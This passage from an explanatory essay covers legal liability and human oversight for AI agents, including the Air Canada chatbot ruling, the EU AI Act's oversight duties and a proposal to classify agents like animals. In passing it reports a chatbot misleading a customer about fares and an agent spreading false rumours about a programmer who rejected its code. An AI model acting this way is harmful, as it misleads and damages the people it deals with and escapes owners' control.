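With these figures, the limit is $500. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the limit falls to about $105. Suppliers often don't mention that they were overpaid, so a company that wants to hear about such errors can hardly punish people who report them. It could raise the penalty for concealment instead, but a harsh penalty also frightens people who merely noticed an error late.

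Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units found that units with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss them. The study was small, but it is a good reason not to treat a rise in reported errors as bad news.

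A company can still reasonably punish someone who hides an error or knowingly ignores a rule they could have followed. For ordinary mistakes, safety specialists ask whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in the same position. The invoice team can test this by planting a copy of the missed error in other reviewers' queues. If half of them also approve it, the screen or the workload probably needs attention, and warning one reviewer would change very little.

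Amazon says it reviews incidents through its "Correction of Error" process whether or not they affected customers. Reviewing small failures is sensible because people are less afraid to be frank when little is at stake.

### When the company has to pay

After a failure, someone outside the company may sue it, a regulator may act against the company or a named manager, and the company may discipline an employee. Each of these has its own legal test, and a company can lose a case even if every employee did what their manager asked.

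The best-known case of a claim by someone outside the firm is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but this contradicted another page of the website, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, said. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

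The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, negligently gave him misleading information, and caused him a loss because he relied on it. It didn't hold that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes. The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it was about a chatbot's words rather than an agent's actions. Still, a supplier who relied on the invoice agent's emailed promise of payment by Friday could make a similar argument.

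California has legislated against a version of Air Canada's argument. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. Good records may therefore help a careful company, for example by showing that it tested the agent after every update.

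In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers must pay for certain harms caused by defective products, even if no one proves they were careless. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a supplier that the invoice agent failed to pay. The supplier would rely on its contract, under which the company owes the money whatever its agent did.

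Courts haven't settled what happens when both sides of a transaction use AI agents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz asks whether a consumer has given informed consent if their agent, rather than the consumer, dealt with a company's terms and disclosures. Companies that let their agents negotiate with suppliers' agents will probably face similar arguments.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

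The AI Act imposes duties on companies ("deployers") that use high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support those people. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the supplier, and then the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

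Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice when something is wrong, resist the tendency to trust the output too much, and override or stop the systems. Together, the two articles come close to providing the conditions a steward needs.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules. Many compliance guides still give the old date of 2 August 2026. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

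Annex III includes AI used for employment, education and credit assessment, according to a summary in National Law Review. The invoice agent probably falls outside it, since it makes decisions about bills rather than people. An AI system that scored the reviewers' performance would probably fall inside it. The company might therefore have heavier duties for the scoring system than for the invoice agent.

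A milder duty already applies to companies that use AI of any kind. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a German works council keeps its say over monitoring software.

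The privacy association IAPP warns that many companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that this is enough. Companies that want to prepare for a failure should record the overseer's name, what training they had, how many hours they get for the job, and when they last stopped the system. The legal minimum of six months of logs may also be too short. If a supplier queries a payment after eight months, a company that kept only the minimum won't be able to tell what its agent read.

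Fines for breaking the deployers' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The company pays these fines, and the Act doesn't make the employee who oversees the system personally liable to the regulator.

### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulation creates personal duties. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it has to show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

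The regime doesn't mention agents, but regulators have already used it after a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. His case suggests that a manager who accepted a vendor's assurances about an agent without testing them would be in a weak position if the agent failed. A manager who limited the agent's authority, checked samples of its work and acted on the results would probably have a good defence, even if the agent still caused harm.

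Only a few executives have this duty. If the invoice team worked for a bank, its regulator would be more likely to question the executive in charge of operations than the clerk who approved the payment. The regime shifts responsibility upwards, away from the moral crumple zone, but executives may protect themselves by asking their staff for more signatures.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has taken a gentler approach. The agentic AI framework that IMDA published in January 2026 is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no new rule. It recommends that companies limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also recommends dividing duties among the company's leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and between the company and its suppliers, rather than relying on one named person.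 Existing law still applies to any harm, and a claimant might cite the framework against a company that ignored it, as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### What can happen to the employee

Most of these rules have little direct effect on the invoice team's reviewers. An outsider who loses money will normally sue the company, which has more money, and regulators impose duties on firms and executives. The main risk to reviewers comes from their own employer, and their protection depends on where they work.

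American employers can dismiss most private-sector employees without finding them at fault, as long as the reason isn't unlawful, such as discrimination. In Britain, an employer that dismisses someone with protection from unfair dismissal must have a fair reason and act reasonably, which for misconduct usually means investigating first. German courts limit what an employer can recover from a worker who causes a loss. A worker who was slightly careless pays nothing, one who was moderately careless pays a share, and one who was grossly negligent may have to pay the full amount.

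These tests differ from the one in *Moffatt*. Suppose a reviewer with 600 invoices to approve in 20 hours lets through one that harms a supplier. A court may find that the company failed to take reasonable care by giving one person so much to check. That workload is also the reviewer's best defence against discipline. If the company dismisses the reviewer to show that it has dealt with the problem, it may then struggle to argue in court that the workload was reasonable.

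It therefore makes sense to finish the factual investigation before starting any disciplinary one, and to tell people at the outset how the company may use their answers. The company may be unable to keep a promise of confidentiality, because a court or regulator can often demand the records.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School, working with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, has proposed that the law sort agents as it once sorted animals. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock rates them on how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", which means how far a responsible party owns and controls them:

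| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear owner** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pitbull: a military AI system |
| **No clear owner** | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock expects some AI agents to end up without owners, either because thousands of them pass work to one another until nobody can trace cause and effect, or because someone sets an agent running and forgets it. Anyone harmed by such an agent would have nobody to sue, as if they had been bitten by a wolf rather than a pet dog. One remedy would be a digital collar that identifies an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse any agent that didn't identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Weinstock takes inspiration from the Charter of the Forest, an English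 law of 1217.

The invoice agent has a clear owner, and its access to money makes it somewhat riskier, less like a Pomeranian and more like a pitbull. Under traditional common law, the Future of Life Institute explains, someone who kept a dangerous wild animal had to pay for any harm it did, however tame it seemed. The owner of a domestic animal was usually liable in this way only after learning that it was dangerous. By analogy, a company would have little excuse for letting the invoice agent carry on once it had found repeated overpayments in its samples.

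The main weakness of the scheme is that it classifies the agent, while much of the danger comes from how people use it. *Acting with AI* (2026) bases liability on the relationship between the person and the system, including who had control, what the person authorised, whether anyone relied on the agent, what was foreseeable, and whether the agent departed from its task. Kiro, for example, asks before acting under its default settings but may not under others. An engineer who approves each step and one who leaves it to run alone are using the same "animal", but it would be odd to judge them by the same rule.

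The category adds little once a court has to examine an agent's settings, permissions and instructions to decide which kind of animal it resembles. This holds even if, as Weinstock could fairly reply, control is part of domestication and a change of settings can therefore change the category. British legislation on self-driving cars assigns responsibility more directly. When the car is driving itself, the manufacturer or software developer is responsible for offences that result from how it drives, rather than the person in the car. The think tank interface proposes a similar scale of autonomy for agents.

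Other scholars doubt that agents need a special scheme. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses the narrower problem that some laws depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and an agent has no intentions in the human sense. It proposes objective standards instead. In the case of the false rumours, a court would ask whether the person who released the agent had taken reasonable care, without having to decide whether the agent meant harm.

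For most companies, the useful part of the Harvard proposal is its warning that agents can become strays when their sponsors leave. The company would still be liable for what those agents did. It could find most strays by listing every agent with a working login each month and checking that a current employee has accepted responsibility for each one.
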